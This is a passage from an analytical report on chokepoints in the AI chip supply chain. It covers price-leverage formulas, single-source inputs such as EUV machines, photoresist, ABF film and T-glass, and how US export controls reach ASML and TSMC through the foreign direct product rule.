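loss of profits ≈ 4 × cost share × ln(price factor)

This counts against the idea that an input making up little of the target's costs can be a chokepoint. If an input is 0.1 percent of costs and s is 1.78, withdrawing 99 percent of its supply raises its price 367-fold but reduces the target's profits by only about 2.3 percent.

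The loss is so small because this version sets the elasticity between broad sectors at 1, the value at which Hulten's theorem holds exactly. As the input's price rises, the target uses less of it and more of everything else. Clayton and colleagues chose this value to keep the formula simple, and their general version allows others. At an elasticity of 0, the target needs the same amount of the input per unit of output, whatever the price. By this report's own calculation from the general formula, the same withdrawal then raises the target's total costs by 37 percent and wipes out 71 percent of its profits. At 85 percent control, total costs would rise by only 1 percent. A cheap input therefore gives serious leverage only when one side controls nearly all of it and no other kind of input can replace it.

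Cost share still matters under both assumptions, since a 367-fold price rise raises total costs more for an input that makes up 1 percent of costs than for one that makes up 0.1 percent. Cost share stops mattering only when production stops altogether.

Clayton and colleagues' best example of a small sector with large leverage is finance. Most countries spend little on it, but the paper estimates that it is an important source of American power, because the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's foreign financial services and the alternatives are poor. This result comes from a model with assumed elasticities, not from observed cases of countries giving in, but it shows how a high supplier share can make up for a low cost share.

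Two simplifications lower the estimates. Clayton and colleagues assume the target is too small to affect world prices, but China is the largest buyer of chip equipment. If it turned to the remaining toolmakers all at once, they would run short of capacity and probably raise their prices. The formula also describes only the medium run, after the target has found the best mix of remaining suppliers. It leaves out the months when a factory is testing a new chemical and cannot yet use it.

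The most serious problem in applying the formula to chips is choosing the category. Clayton and colleagues warn that their broad sectors can hide narrower inputs that China controls, and they mention rare earths and other minerals that matter to semiconductors. Broad categories also hide Europe's position in chip tools. At s = 1.78, Europe's 23 percent share of all fabrication tools gives a price factor of 1.4, but for EUV machines alone, which only Europe supplies, the factor is infinite. A category can also be too narrow, because every company supplies 100 percent of its own brand. The right category contains all the products a buyer could switch between, and identifying them takes engineering knowledge as much as economics.

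### Joint threats

A state that controls several inputs can threaten to withhold them all at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models such joint threats. Firms in the model receive goods before paying for them, and a supplier's only way to punish a customer that doesn't pay is to refuse to sell to it again. A powerful state can arrange for many suppliers to refuse together if the customer breaks any one of its agreements. The customer then has more to lose, so the state can demand more, up to the point where obeying would be as bad for the customer as losing all those supplies. Washington used this kind of pressure when it demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and third countries. The trade was outside American jurisdiction, but the banks valued their business with the United States more.

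How much a joint threat adds depends on how easily the inputs can replace each other. Suppose two countries each supply 45 percent of a specialised tool, and the elasticity of substitution, s, is 1.78. If one country withdraws, the price factor is 2.2. If both withdraw, the price factor is 19, because each country's toolmakers were the target's main alternative to the other's.

A ban on a second input may add nothing at first if the two inputs do different jobs. A factory that has stopped for lack of photoresist loses no more output when it also runs out of etching gas. The second ban matters only if the factory has replaced the photoresist or if the ban blocks a way around the first one. Moll and colleagues stress that an open economy can import gas-intensive products instead of making them. A country without photoresist could likewise import finished chips, unless the states withholding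 the photoresist also withhold the chips.

### Must a chokepoint be expensive?

Khan and colleagues define a chokepoint for China's chip industry as an item that advanced chip production needs, that only the United States and its allies make, and that China has little or no ability to make. Their list includes EUV and immersion DUV lithography machines, design software, core IP, photoresists and several kinds of testing and inspection tools.

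In an endnote, Khan and colleagues add four traits that make a chokepoint more robust. The item is tangible and difficult to steal or copy, it is expensive, and making it takes know-how that skilled people cannot easily write down. It also has few suppliers, especially where high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out.

The requirement that a chokepoint input be expensive fits poorly with the rest of the analysis, which lists photoresists, although factories spend little on them, and design software, one of the smallest segments. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, has no such requirement and defines a chokepoint by a dominant market share and a lack of alternatives.

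Khan and colleagues do not explain in the endnote why price should matter, but there are decent reasons. A cheap input costs little to stockpile. Two years' supply of something that makes up 0.1 percent of costs takes 0.2 percent of one year's budget, plus storage, provided it does not spoil. Small drums of chemicals are also easier to smuggle than a lithography machine, which needs the maker's engineers to install it. And a buyer can afford a wasteful substitute that no one would normally consider, because paying ten times the usual price for that same 0.1 percent input would raise total costs by only 0.9 percent.

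These reasons all concern how long a chokepoint will hold, which may be what Khan and colleagues mean by "robust". None of them implies that losing an expensive item does more damage while the cut-off lasts. A low price even makes a state's threat easier to believe, because its suppliers have less revenue to lose. It can also protect the monopoly in normal times, since few companies will spend years developing a product to enter a tiny market.

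High price may also be a proxy for high development cost, which would be better to measure. The two often go together, but a cheap chemical can take years of trial and error to perfect, and a machine may be expensive only because it contains a lot of ordinary steel. Price per unit also differs from cost share. A $1 million spare part can be less than a thousandth of what a large factory spends in a year.

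So an item's price is weak evidence of how long a chokepoint will last. The other three marks are more direct evidence, and a cheap material can have all of them.

### Running out and wearing out

How quickly a cut-off does harm depends on whether the factory uses up the input. Photoresist and etching gas are consumables, so a factory has to keep buying them to stay open. When deliveries stop, it can run only until its stocks are gone, though finished chips will keep coming out for some weeks after that because some wafers will already be past the last step that needs the missing chemical.

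Stockpiles can determine whether a threat works. Germany kept importing Russian gas for five months after March 2022, when some people were calling for an immediate embargo, and many Germans later credited those imports with getting the country through the winter. Moll and colleagues disagree. They calculate that without the extra Russian gas, storage would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of the winter, compared with the actual level of about 65 percent. If they are right, Germany overestimated Russia's leverage partly because it underestimated how much gas it had in storage and could buy elsewhere.

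Machines are different because the factory keeps the ones it has already bought, so a ban on new sales stops it from growing but does not shut it down. Existing output falls only as machines break down, and faster if the ban also covers spare parts and repairs. The table below shows an invented example of a factory that has 20 machines and had planned to add 5 at the start of each year. The last column assumes that, without foreign parts and service, a tenth of the machines fail every year.

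| Year of the ban | Machines planned | Machines if only new sales stop | Machines if parts and service stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 (20% below plan) | 18 (28% below plan) |
| 2 | 30 | 20 (33%) | 16.2 (46%) |
| 3 | 35 | 20 (43%) | 14.6 (58%) |
| 4 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 13.1 (67%) |

Suppose instead that the factory can buy all the machines it wants but loses a consumable. It has three months of stock and needs eighteen months to qualify another supplier, so it makes nothing for fifteen months. By the end of the first year it has lost 75 percent of its planned output, compared with 20 percent under the ban on new machines. But these losses stop once the factory qualifies another supplier, while losses from the machine ban continue. Early in the fourth year, the total output lost to the machine ban overtakes the total lost to the consumable ban.

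Economists normally expect a lost input to do the most harm at the start, because production takes time to adapt. *What If?* (2022), Moll and his co-authors' forecast for German gas, gives this reason in its appendix. The pattern holds for consumables once stocks have run out. With machines, the loss starts small and grows for as long as the target wants to expand and can't build its own. A government would therefore do better to withhold consumables if it wants a concession within months, and machines if it wants to hold a rival back for a decade.

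Like the machines, AI chips remain usable after a ban on new sales, so a company that trains AI models can keep running the ones in its data centres for years. The ban stops the company from adding the computing power it had planned. That is a serious loss in a field where companies keep increasing the computing power they use, but it matters little to a company that already has all the chips it needs.

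## Which inputs to an AI chip have one source, and what they are worth

Nvidia's AI processor for 2026, Rubin, puts two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one package. Nvidia's engineers lay out the dies with software mainly from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC prints the dies with ASML's EUV machines, which need photoresist and masks that depend on Japanese suppliers. Korean and American firms make the memory, and TSMC joins it to the dies. The joined chips sit on a substrate, a small circuit board whose layers contain Japanese insulating film and Japanese glass cloth.

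One company or one country dominates nearly all of these markets, but some inputs can still be replaced. Only one company makes EUV machines, while three companies in two countries make HBM. Other inputs have alternatives that cost more, work less well or come from the same country as the dominant product.

### More than fifty concentrated markets

The longest list of candidates is still that of Varas and colleagues, who counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region had over 65 percent of the market. The count uses 2019 data, and Varadarajan and colleagues repeated it in 2024 without updating it. At least 38 of the points are types of equipment. American firms lead in 23 of these, including tools for doping and process control, Japanese firms in 12 and European firms in 3. Equipment makes up a large part, probably most, of the concentrated markets, but only 12 percent of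 the industry's value added in BCG's breakdown by country.

The total depends on how finely one divides the markets. Khan and colleagues split lithography tools alone into eleven kinds, and treating lithography as one market would make the list much shorter. The 65 percent threshold is also low. In the price formula of Clayton and colleagues, with an elasticity of 1.78, withdrawing 65 percent of the foreign supply multiplies the price by 3.8, while withdrawing 95 percent multiplies it by 47.

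In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Varas and Varadarajan (2021) warn in the heading above the count that the points do not all carry the same risk. Ranking them by risk requires knowing what suppliers in other regions could offer and how soon they could deliver it.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one chip layer, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto the wafer. The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* uses to explain the company's progress, sets the limit on detail:

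smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) can print lines as narrow as about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the limit is about 12 nanometres on ASML's standard EUV machines (NA = 0.33) and about 7 on its newest ones (NA = 0.55).

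No ordinary lamp or laser produces light of this wavelength at the necessary power. In ASML's machine, a nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet and turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors shape it and direct it onto the mask. The mask, a patterned mirror, reflects the light into a last set of mirrors that focuses the image on the wafer. The machine uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum.

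Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light. If the light reflects eleven times on its way to the wafer, only about 2 percent of it (0.7¹¹) arrives. The source therefore has to be extremely bright for the machine to be fast enough to pay for itself. ASML's current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour. In April 2025 the company demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, after 25 years of engineering.

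### Why nobody else sells one

The German firm Zeiss makes all of ASML's mirrors and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, on a surface whose errors must stay far below a nanometre. A rival would have to learn both to polish such a surface and to measure it precisely enough to find the errors that need correcting. ASML warns its shareholders that it would effectively be unable to conduct its business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long.

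Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns, makes the light source, and Trumpf of Germany makes the laser that drives it. Research groups have built EUV sources in laboratories, but it is much harder to build one that runs day and night for years in a factory without tin debris coating the mirror that collects the light.

A newcomer would also have to make the parts work together. ASML buys about 80 percent of its materials and parts from 5,100 suppliers. The finished machine must align each pattern with the one below it to within about a nanometre while the wafer moves at high speed, and a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can spoil the result. ASML's software measures these errors and corrects them chip by chip. The company has tuned this software on machines in customers' factories, and a newcomer has no such machines to learn from.

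Copying the design would therefore not be enough, and ASML's history suggests that the remaining work could take many years. Researchers first demonstrated the technique in 1986, but EUV machines entered modern factories only in 2018, after ASML had invested $8 billion, according to Varas and colleagues. Canon and Nikon, ASML's main competitors in DUV, sell no EUV machines. A follower would at least know that the method works, but ten years still looks like a minimum for one starting from nothing. China's programme already has something to build on.

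Counting EUV suppliers by region reveals little about who could stop production. Varas and colleagues mention more than 5,000 suppliers, of which 32 percent are Dutch, 27 percent North American, 27 percent Asian and 14 percent from the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This count gives Zeiss the same weight as a firm that makes brackets. Cost is no better a guide. About three quarters of the cost of the light source comes from Europe, but ASML still depends on Cymer's work in San Diego, which is one reason Washington, as well as The Hague, has had a say in exports of the machines. The machines also contain rare-earth magnets, and in early 2024 ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on exports of these magnets.

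Only ASML makes EUV scanners, but chipmakers can also print fine patterns with immersion DUV, at a higher cost. They split a pattern into several parts and print them one after another, as TSMC did for its first 7-nanometre chips. This takes more masks and more steps, each of which adds its own errors, and the extra cost grows as the patterns shrink. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion machines, so the Netherlands and Japan could together block this method as well.

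EUV machines made up 48 percent of ASML's €24.5 billion revenue from new systems in 2025, according to *ASML 2025* (Li 2026). That is about €11.7 billion ($13 billion), or some €245 million for each of the 48 machines. EUV revenue was less than 2 percent of that year's chip sales. It must be higher now, as ASML (2026) expects total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion this year, up from €32.7 billion.

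A ban on new sales alone would take a long time to reduce existing output, because about 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A ban on service would reduce it faster. Owners paid ASML €8.2 billion for upkeep and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

### Photoresist, tracks and masks

An EUV machine can't print anything until another machine, called a track, has coated the wafer with photoresist. The track also bakes and develops the wafer after exposure, so factories connect it directly to the EUV machine. Japanese firms had over 90 percent of the market for tracks in 2019 and 90 percent of the market for photoresist, according to Varas and colleagues. One company, Tokyo Electron, makes nearly all the Japanese tracks. Several large Japanese companies make photoresist, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm.

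In normal times, competition among several photoresist suppliers is enough to keep prices in check, but it would not help a chipmaker if the Japanese government told all of them to stop selling. The world market is only about $3 billion a year by rough trade estimates, and EUV resists are a small part of it. A stockpile would be cheap to buy, but many photoresists keep for less than a year. Switching is also slow, because a factory adjusts its exposure, baking and etching to one particular resist and has to repeat much of that work for another. An existing maker outside Japan would probably need one to three years to fill the gap, toward the longer end for EUV resists.

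Lam Research, an American toolmaker, now sells equipment that deposits photoresist as a dry film from a vapour, which makes liquid resist and parts of the track unnecessary. A large memory maker has chosen it for production. If processor makers adopt it too, Japan could lose some of its position in photoresist and tracks even if no other country learns to copy its products.

Masks give Japan two more strong positions. An EUV mask starts as a blank, a glass plate with the same kind of layered mirror coating as the optics and almost no defects. The Japanese companies Hoya and AGC make practically all of these blanks, and their combined blank sales are probably below $1 billion. A factory uses up photoresist with every wafer, but it can use one set of masks for many thousands of wafers. A ban on blanks would therefore have little effect at first on a factory printing existing designs. It would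 affect new designs immediately, and existing ones when their masks wear out.

Lasertec, a company in Yokohama, is the only seller of machines that inspect finished EUV masks using EUV light. Its total sales were about ¥250 billion ($1.7 billion) in the year to June 2025, and these machines account for only part of that. Chipmakers can also inspect masks with longer-wavelength light or electron beams, or print a test wafer and look for defects there. These methods are slower or miss more defects, so losing Lasertec would reduce the number of good chips per wafer rather than stop production.

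Losing an input can be dangerous even when no country dominates its supply. One example is C4F6, a gas used to etch flash memory and some advanced processors. Varas and colleagues put sales at about $250 million in 2019, of which Japan supplied 40 percent, Russia 25 percent and South Korea 23 percent. They estimate that losing the supply from any one of these countries, worth $60 million to $100 million, would cost flash memory makers $10 billion to $18 billion in revenue, and that output could stay low for two to three years.

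That is about 175 times the value of the lost gas, but the ratio in effect assumes that factories cannot substitute anything for the gas (an elasticity of substitution of zero). A loss of $60 million to $100 million is 24 to 40 percent of the gas supply, and $10 billion to $18 billion is about the same proportion of the flash memory market at the time. Varas and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that a factory cannot switch gases once it has calibrated its process. They also mention an alternative that etches more slowly, so some substitution must be possible for a factory willing to recalibrate.

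### Insulating film and glass cloth

An insulating film separates the many layers of copper wiring in a substrate. For advanced processors, the film is nearly always Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by a Japanese company better known for seasonings. Ajinomoto is said to have more than 95 percent of the market, according to TrendForce (2026), which cites a Japanese broadcaster. The figure seems to come from Ajinomoto itself, since GII's *ABF(味之素積層膜)* attributes a share of over 95 percent to the company's disclosures.

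Estimates of the market's size differ more. A market survey, *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)*, puts it at $514 million in 2024, with about 99 percent of production in Japan. MarketsandMarkets' *Ajinomoto Build-up Film Market* puts it at $11.56 billion in 2026, or 22 times as much. The higher figure can't be right for the film alone, because the whole Ajinomoto group, including its food business, sells about $10 billion of goods a year. That figure may include the substrates that contain the film. Half a billion dollars is much more plausible, though it is also a research firm's estimate.

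Ajinomoto's rival Sekisui sells a similar film and is trying to get substrate makers to approve it. Sekisui is a useful alternative for a buyer worried about a fire in Ajinomoto's factory, but not for one worried about action by the Japanese government, since Sekisui is Japanese too. The same survey lists small producers in Taiwan and mainland China, but together they make only about 1 percent of output and would need years to grow enough to matter.

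Demand is rising because one advanced AI chip takes about ten times as much ABF as a PC chip, by Counterpoint Research's estimate. Ajinomoto told customers to expect a 30% price increase from the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*. The market is worth about half a billion dollars a year, so the increase would cost all buyers together roughly $150 million a year, which is a few hours' revenue for Nvidia. Ajinomoto is planning another plant, but construction will start only in 2028 and production in 2032. That schedule is meant to meet future demand, so an emergency project could be faster.

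The glass cloth is inside the core of the substrate. A large package would warp if the substrate expanded much more than the silicon as the processor heated up and cooled down. T-glass, which expands very little, prevents this. Nittobo, another Japanese firm, makes about 90 percent of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) gives the same share. Neither explains where the figure comes from, so both may be repeating one original estimate.

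During a shortage of T-glass, prices rose by 20 to 30 percent, and delivery times for laminates made from it grew from 8–10 weeks to more than 20, Tom's Hardware reports. Buyers would have switched to comparable cloth if it had been available elsewhere. Nvidia went directly to Nittobo to secure supplies, which an industry analyst had never seen a chip company do in that market. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan as well, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026).

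Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese firms make cloth similar to Nittobo's, but too much of their output is defective. The Japanese company Asahi Kasei entered the market in April 2026, DIGITIMES reports. The difficulty, and therefore the chokepoint, is in making the glass rather than weaving it. Nittobo melts its own composition at 1,600 to 1,700°C by a method that competitors have struggled to reproduce, but it is willing to let Nanya Plastics, a competitor, weave about a fifth of its cloth by 2027.

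Nittobo's accounts allow a better estimate of the value than the trade press does. Its electronic materials business sold goods worth ¥14.6 billion to outside customers between April and June 2026, according to Nittobo's *Consolidated Financial Results* (2026). The company expects the business to have full-year sales of ¥77.8 billion, or a little over $500 million, including sales to the company's other divisions. Some of that comes from other kinds of glass, so if Nittobo has 90 percent of the T-glass market, world sales of T-glass must be below $600 million. So the film and the cloth together cost about $1 billion a year, little more than 0.1 percent of chip sales.

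The business made an operating profit of ¥7.0 billion in the quarter, up 70 percent from a year earlier and equal to 39 percent of its sales, including internal sales. Nittobo has market power but isn't using all of it. In August it said it planned no further price increases for T-glass, although demand still exceeded supply. According to a May report, it prefers stable prices while it expands and strengthens its position. It aims to triple its March 2026 capacity by March 2029, and its president expects even that to fall short. If Nittobo needs about three years to triple its output, a newcomer that first has to master the glass will probably need at least two to replace a meaningful part of Nittobo's output.

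### Taiwan's factories and Korea's memory

The inputs with the highest sales also have strong suppliers, but most of these suppliers have real competitors. TSMC had about $122 billion in sales in 2025, roughly $80 billion of it from wafers at 7 nanometres and below. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but moving a processor from TSMC to either of them means redoing much of the physical design, because each factory has its own design rules. They also lack the spare capacity to take over TSMC's orders.

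Varas and colleagues estimate that if Taiwan's foundries produced nothing for a year, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue at 2019 levels and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion, or 12 times as much. The total damage would be far greater than for C4F6, but the ratio is far below C4F6's 175 because chips make up a substantial part of a device's cost. Replacing the lost factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

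Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced capacity has probably fallen from 92 percent in 2019, since TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona. The first of those dies had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's advanced packaging brings in roughly a tenth of its revenue, or $12 billion, and in recent years it has limited the supply of AI chips as much as fabrication has. But advanced packaging is easier to copy than leading-edge fabrication. ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and Intel all offer versions of it, so the shortage comes more from a lack of capacity than from know-how that only TSMC has.

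HBM sales were about $35 billion in 2025. SK hynix had more than half of the market and Samsung a smaller share, which gave South Korea about 80 percent, and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest. HBM consists of stacked memory dies joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections, and only these three firms can make the newest versions in large quantities. South Korea could cause a severe shortage by itself, but it could not cut off the United States completely, and a Korean ban on sales to another target would increase Micron's orders. Washington and Seoul together could deny the newest HBM to almost anyone, so it is a chokepoint only when they act together.

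### Software, quartz and two metals

Design software comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but has a German parent. Varas and colleagues put the three firms' combined market share at 85 percent, compared with CSIS's figure of 70 percent. Synopsys and Cadence had combined revenue of about $12 billion in their 2025 financial years, including core IP and some other products. Chinese firms sell tools for parts of the design work, but a complete set of tools that a leading foundry has approved for its newest process is harder to replace.

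Software differs from both consumables and machines. A customer who is cut off can often keep running its existing copy, legally or not. But each new generation of chips requires updated tools and data that match the foundry's process, so the old copy becomes less useful even though nothing in it breaks. Replacing the full set of tools would probably take five years or more, and much less for older chips.

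High-purity quartz is used near the start of the supply chain, in the crucibles where wafer makers melt silicon. Impurities in the quartz would contaminate the silicon. Most of the purest natural quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Trade estimates of its share range from 70 to 90 percent, and estimates of its sales range from a few hundred million dollars to about $1 billion. The mines are in the United States, but the two companies that operate them have European owners. Quartz from other deposits and synthetic quartz are more expensive alternatives, but crucibles are such a small part of the cost of a wafer that buyers could afford to pay several times as much for the quartz.

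China produces at least 98 percent of the world's newly refined gallium and about 60 percent of its germanium. Neither market is worth much more than several hundred million dollars a year. Rubin's dies are made of silicon and contain at most traces of germanium, so a shortage of either metal would not stop TSMC from making them. The metals matter more elsewhere in the data centre, where some power converters and the lasers that send data through optical fibres use gallium.

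China's position in gallium is also a matter of cost, not geology. Refiners extract gallium as a by-product of aluminium production, which many countries have, and several of those countries made it until cheap Chinese supplies drove them out. This pattern is common among critical raw materials. Varas and colleagues found that China led in mining 9 of 17 such materials but in refining 14. Building a refinery is easier than finding a mineral deposit, so other countries could plausibly replace most of China's gallium in two to three years if a government guaranteed a price.

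### Sales, share and time to replace

The table lists the inputs by yearly sales. Each share is that of the company or country named, and each time is an estimate of how long a well-funded target would need to replace most of what it lost. Varas and colleagues give the times for fabrication and C4F6. The other times are judgments based on the evidence above and could easily be wrong by a year or two, and by more for EUV.

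| Input | Yearly sales ($ billion) | Main source and share (%) | Type | Years to replace | Basis for sales figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | about 80 | Taiwan, 92 (2019) | Service | 3 or more | TSMC's revenue, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 35 | South Korea, about 80 | Component | 2–4 | Industry estimate, 2025 |
| EUV machines | 13 | ASML, 100 | Machine | 10 or more | ASML's revenue, 2025 |
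| Design software | about 12 | Three US-based firms, 70–85 | Licence | 5 or more | Revenue of two firms, 2025 |
| Resist tracks | 3–4 | Japan, over 90 (2019) | Machine | 3–5 | Rough trade estimate |
| Photoresist | about 3 | Japan, 90 (2019) | Consumable | 1–3 | Rough trade estimate |
| EUV mask inspection | under 1.7 | Lasertec, 100 | Machine | 5 or more | Lasertec's total sales |
| EUV mask blanks | under 1 | Japan, nearly 100 | Reusable | 3–5 | Rough trade estimate |
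| High-purity quartz | under 1 | United States, 70–90 | Consumable | 1–3 | Rough trade estimate |
| Gallium | under 1 | China, 98 or more | Consumable | 2–3 | Rough trade estimate |
| Germanium | under 1 | China, about 60 | Consumable | 1–3 | Rough trade estimate |
| T-glass | under 0.6 | Nittobo, about 90 | Consumable | 2–3 | Nittobo's segment target, 2026 |
| Insulating film (ABF) | about 0.5 | Ajinomoto, over 95 | Consumable | 2–3 | Market survey, 2024 |
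| Etching gas C4F6 | 0.25 | Japan, 40 | Consumable | 2–3 | BCG estimate, 2019 |

Sales are a poor guide to supplier share. When the 14 inputs are ranked by sales and then by supplier share, using the midpoint of each range, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. HBM sales are about seventy times ABF sales, but a buyer cut off by the main supplying country could still get HBM from Micron, while it would have almost no other source of ABF.

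The correlation between sales and time to replace looks stronger, at about 0.5, but it depends on judgments about how long replacement would take. Subtracting one year from the estimates for fabrication and HBM, which is well within their margin of error, reduces it to almost zero.

The list is also a biased sample, because it includes only inputs that looked hard to replace. Most of the other materials that chip factories use presumably have several suppliers in several countries. A random sample of all inputs might show a different correlation, in either direction. The table therefore can't show that inputs with tiny sales are usually chokepoints, but ABF and T-glass show that such inputs can be hard to replace.

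## The case that leverage belongs to the state that can command the supplier

ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, is Dutch, but the Dutch government did not decide alone to keep them from China. American officials pressed it for months before it let ASML's licence to export one lapse in 2019. A bill now before the US Congress would put ASML's sales to China under American rules if the Dutch don't tighten their own. If Washington can make ASML obey, a good part of the leverage from its monopoly is American, even though value-added tables count ASML as European.

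### Position and authority

The theory behind this view comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that in networks such as banking and the internet, a newcomer usually connects to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

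To get data from a hub or cut others off from it, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let officials give it orders. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from SWIFT's computer centre in Virginia. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012, when both the EU and Washington wanted it to, and again in 2018, when Washington wanted it to but European governments did not.

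"Weaponized Interdependence" uses the internet as a contrasting case. American companies ran many of its hubs, and American law let intelligence agencies collect data from them. No comparable law let officials order those companies to cut off a foreign rival, so Washington could use the internet for surveillance but not as a chokepoint.

On this account, a country can earn a large share of an industry's income, or even host a monopolist, and still have little leverage if its officials lack the authority to give the supplier orders or another government has more. The theory is less helpful when two governments claim authority over the same firm, such as ASML. Which one prevails then depends on what each can do to the firm if it disobeys.

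### How the foreign direct product rule works

US export law covers goods in the United States and American-made goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can also claim authority over foreign goods in two ways. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under American law if controlled American parts make up more than a set fraction of its value, normally 25 percent for sales to China. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

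Suppose Huawei orders a phone processor from TSMC. The factory is in Taiwan and no American company takes part in the sale. The BIS rule can still apply if TSMC uses certain American software or technology directly, or if its factory contains major equipment that is itself a product of such technology. TSMC's chips meet this condition because its production lines include American etching, deposition and inspection tools. TSMC then needs an American licence if the rule also covers this type of product and this buyer or destination, and if TSMC knows or should know where the chip is going.

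The equipment condition depends on whether a factory uses American tools, not on their market share. The rule would reach just as far if American firms had 10 percent of the tool market instead of 44 percent, as long as every advanced factory used at least one of their major machines. Market share affects only how hard it would be to build a factory without American tools.

BIS has widened the rule in stages:

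| Date | Buyers or destinations | Foreign-made goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Chips and related goods made to Huawei's own designs |
| August 2020 | The same | A much wider range of goods, whoever designed them |
| October 2022 | China, with stricter terms for supercomputers and 28 listed organisations | Advanced AI chips, and most goods for the supercomputers |
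| December 2024 | China, with stricter terms for listed chip factories | Chipmaking tools, including some that merely contain a chip made with American technology |

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei within days of the first change and made its last deliveries that September. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's sales in 2019, but the company stood to lose more by disobeying. BIS can fine companies. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, paid $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of drives without a licence. BIS can also forbid everyone else to supply a company with American goods. A foundry that could not get parts and service for its American tools would soon have trouble running them.

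The rule's legal text works on a foreign firm only if the firm depends on something Washington can withhold and its own government is willing to let it comply, as Taiwan's was.

### What happened to ASML's licences

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They checked whether American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, which would have let them block it, and found that they did not. They then tried to persuade the Dutch, giving Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had expired at the end of June, and the Dutch never renewed it. ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML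 exports unacceptable*).

The 25 percent threshold is a cost share, and it was a bad measure of how much an EUV machine depended on American work. At today's average price of about €245 million, a machine could contain €61 million of controlled American parts without falling under American law. Yet it could not print without the light source that Cymer makes in San Diego.

Export controls on immersion DUV machines took longer to settle. In October 2022 BIS barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023. That March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the government would require licences for the most advanced immersion machines. She cited national security and named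 neither China nor ASML. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer models.

Two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, could also help make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS cut the de minimis threshold for these machines from 25 percent to zero when they were going to advanced Chinese factories, so any controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under American rules. But it exempted machines from any country that put them on its own control list. The rule took effect that November, and ASML complied. For nearly ten months it needed American permission to send some Dutch machines to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch put both models on their list, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague.

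The best evidence that Washington can command ASML is that it wrote a rule, the company obeyed, and the Dutch got their authority back by adopting nearly the same rule. But the episode involved only a few factories, and the Dutch had their own security reasons for controls. It does not show what would happen if The Hague flatly refused.

When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it again exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. Washington then made no substantive changes to its chip controls for well over a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and Congress took up the matter itself.

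### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would make this method a legal duty. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments would have to list the tools and Chinese factories it covers. Meanwhile, they would ask allied governments to stop sales of those tools to China and almost all sales and servicing to the listed factories. After 150 days they would have to certify, for each ally that makes such tools, either that it had done so or that diplomacy had failed. If it had failed, Commerce would have to impose American controls on that ally's exports.

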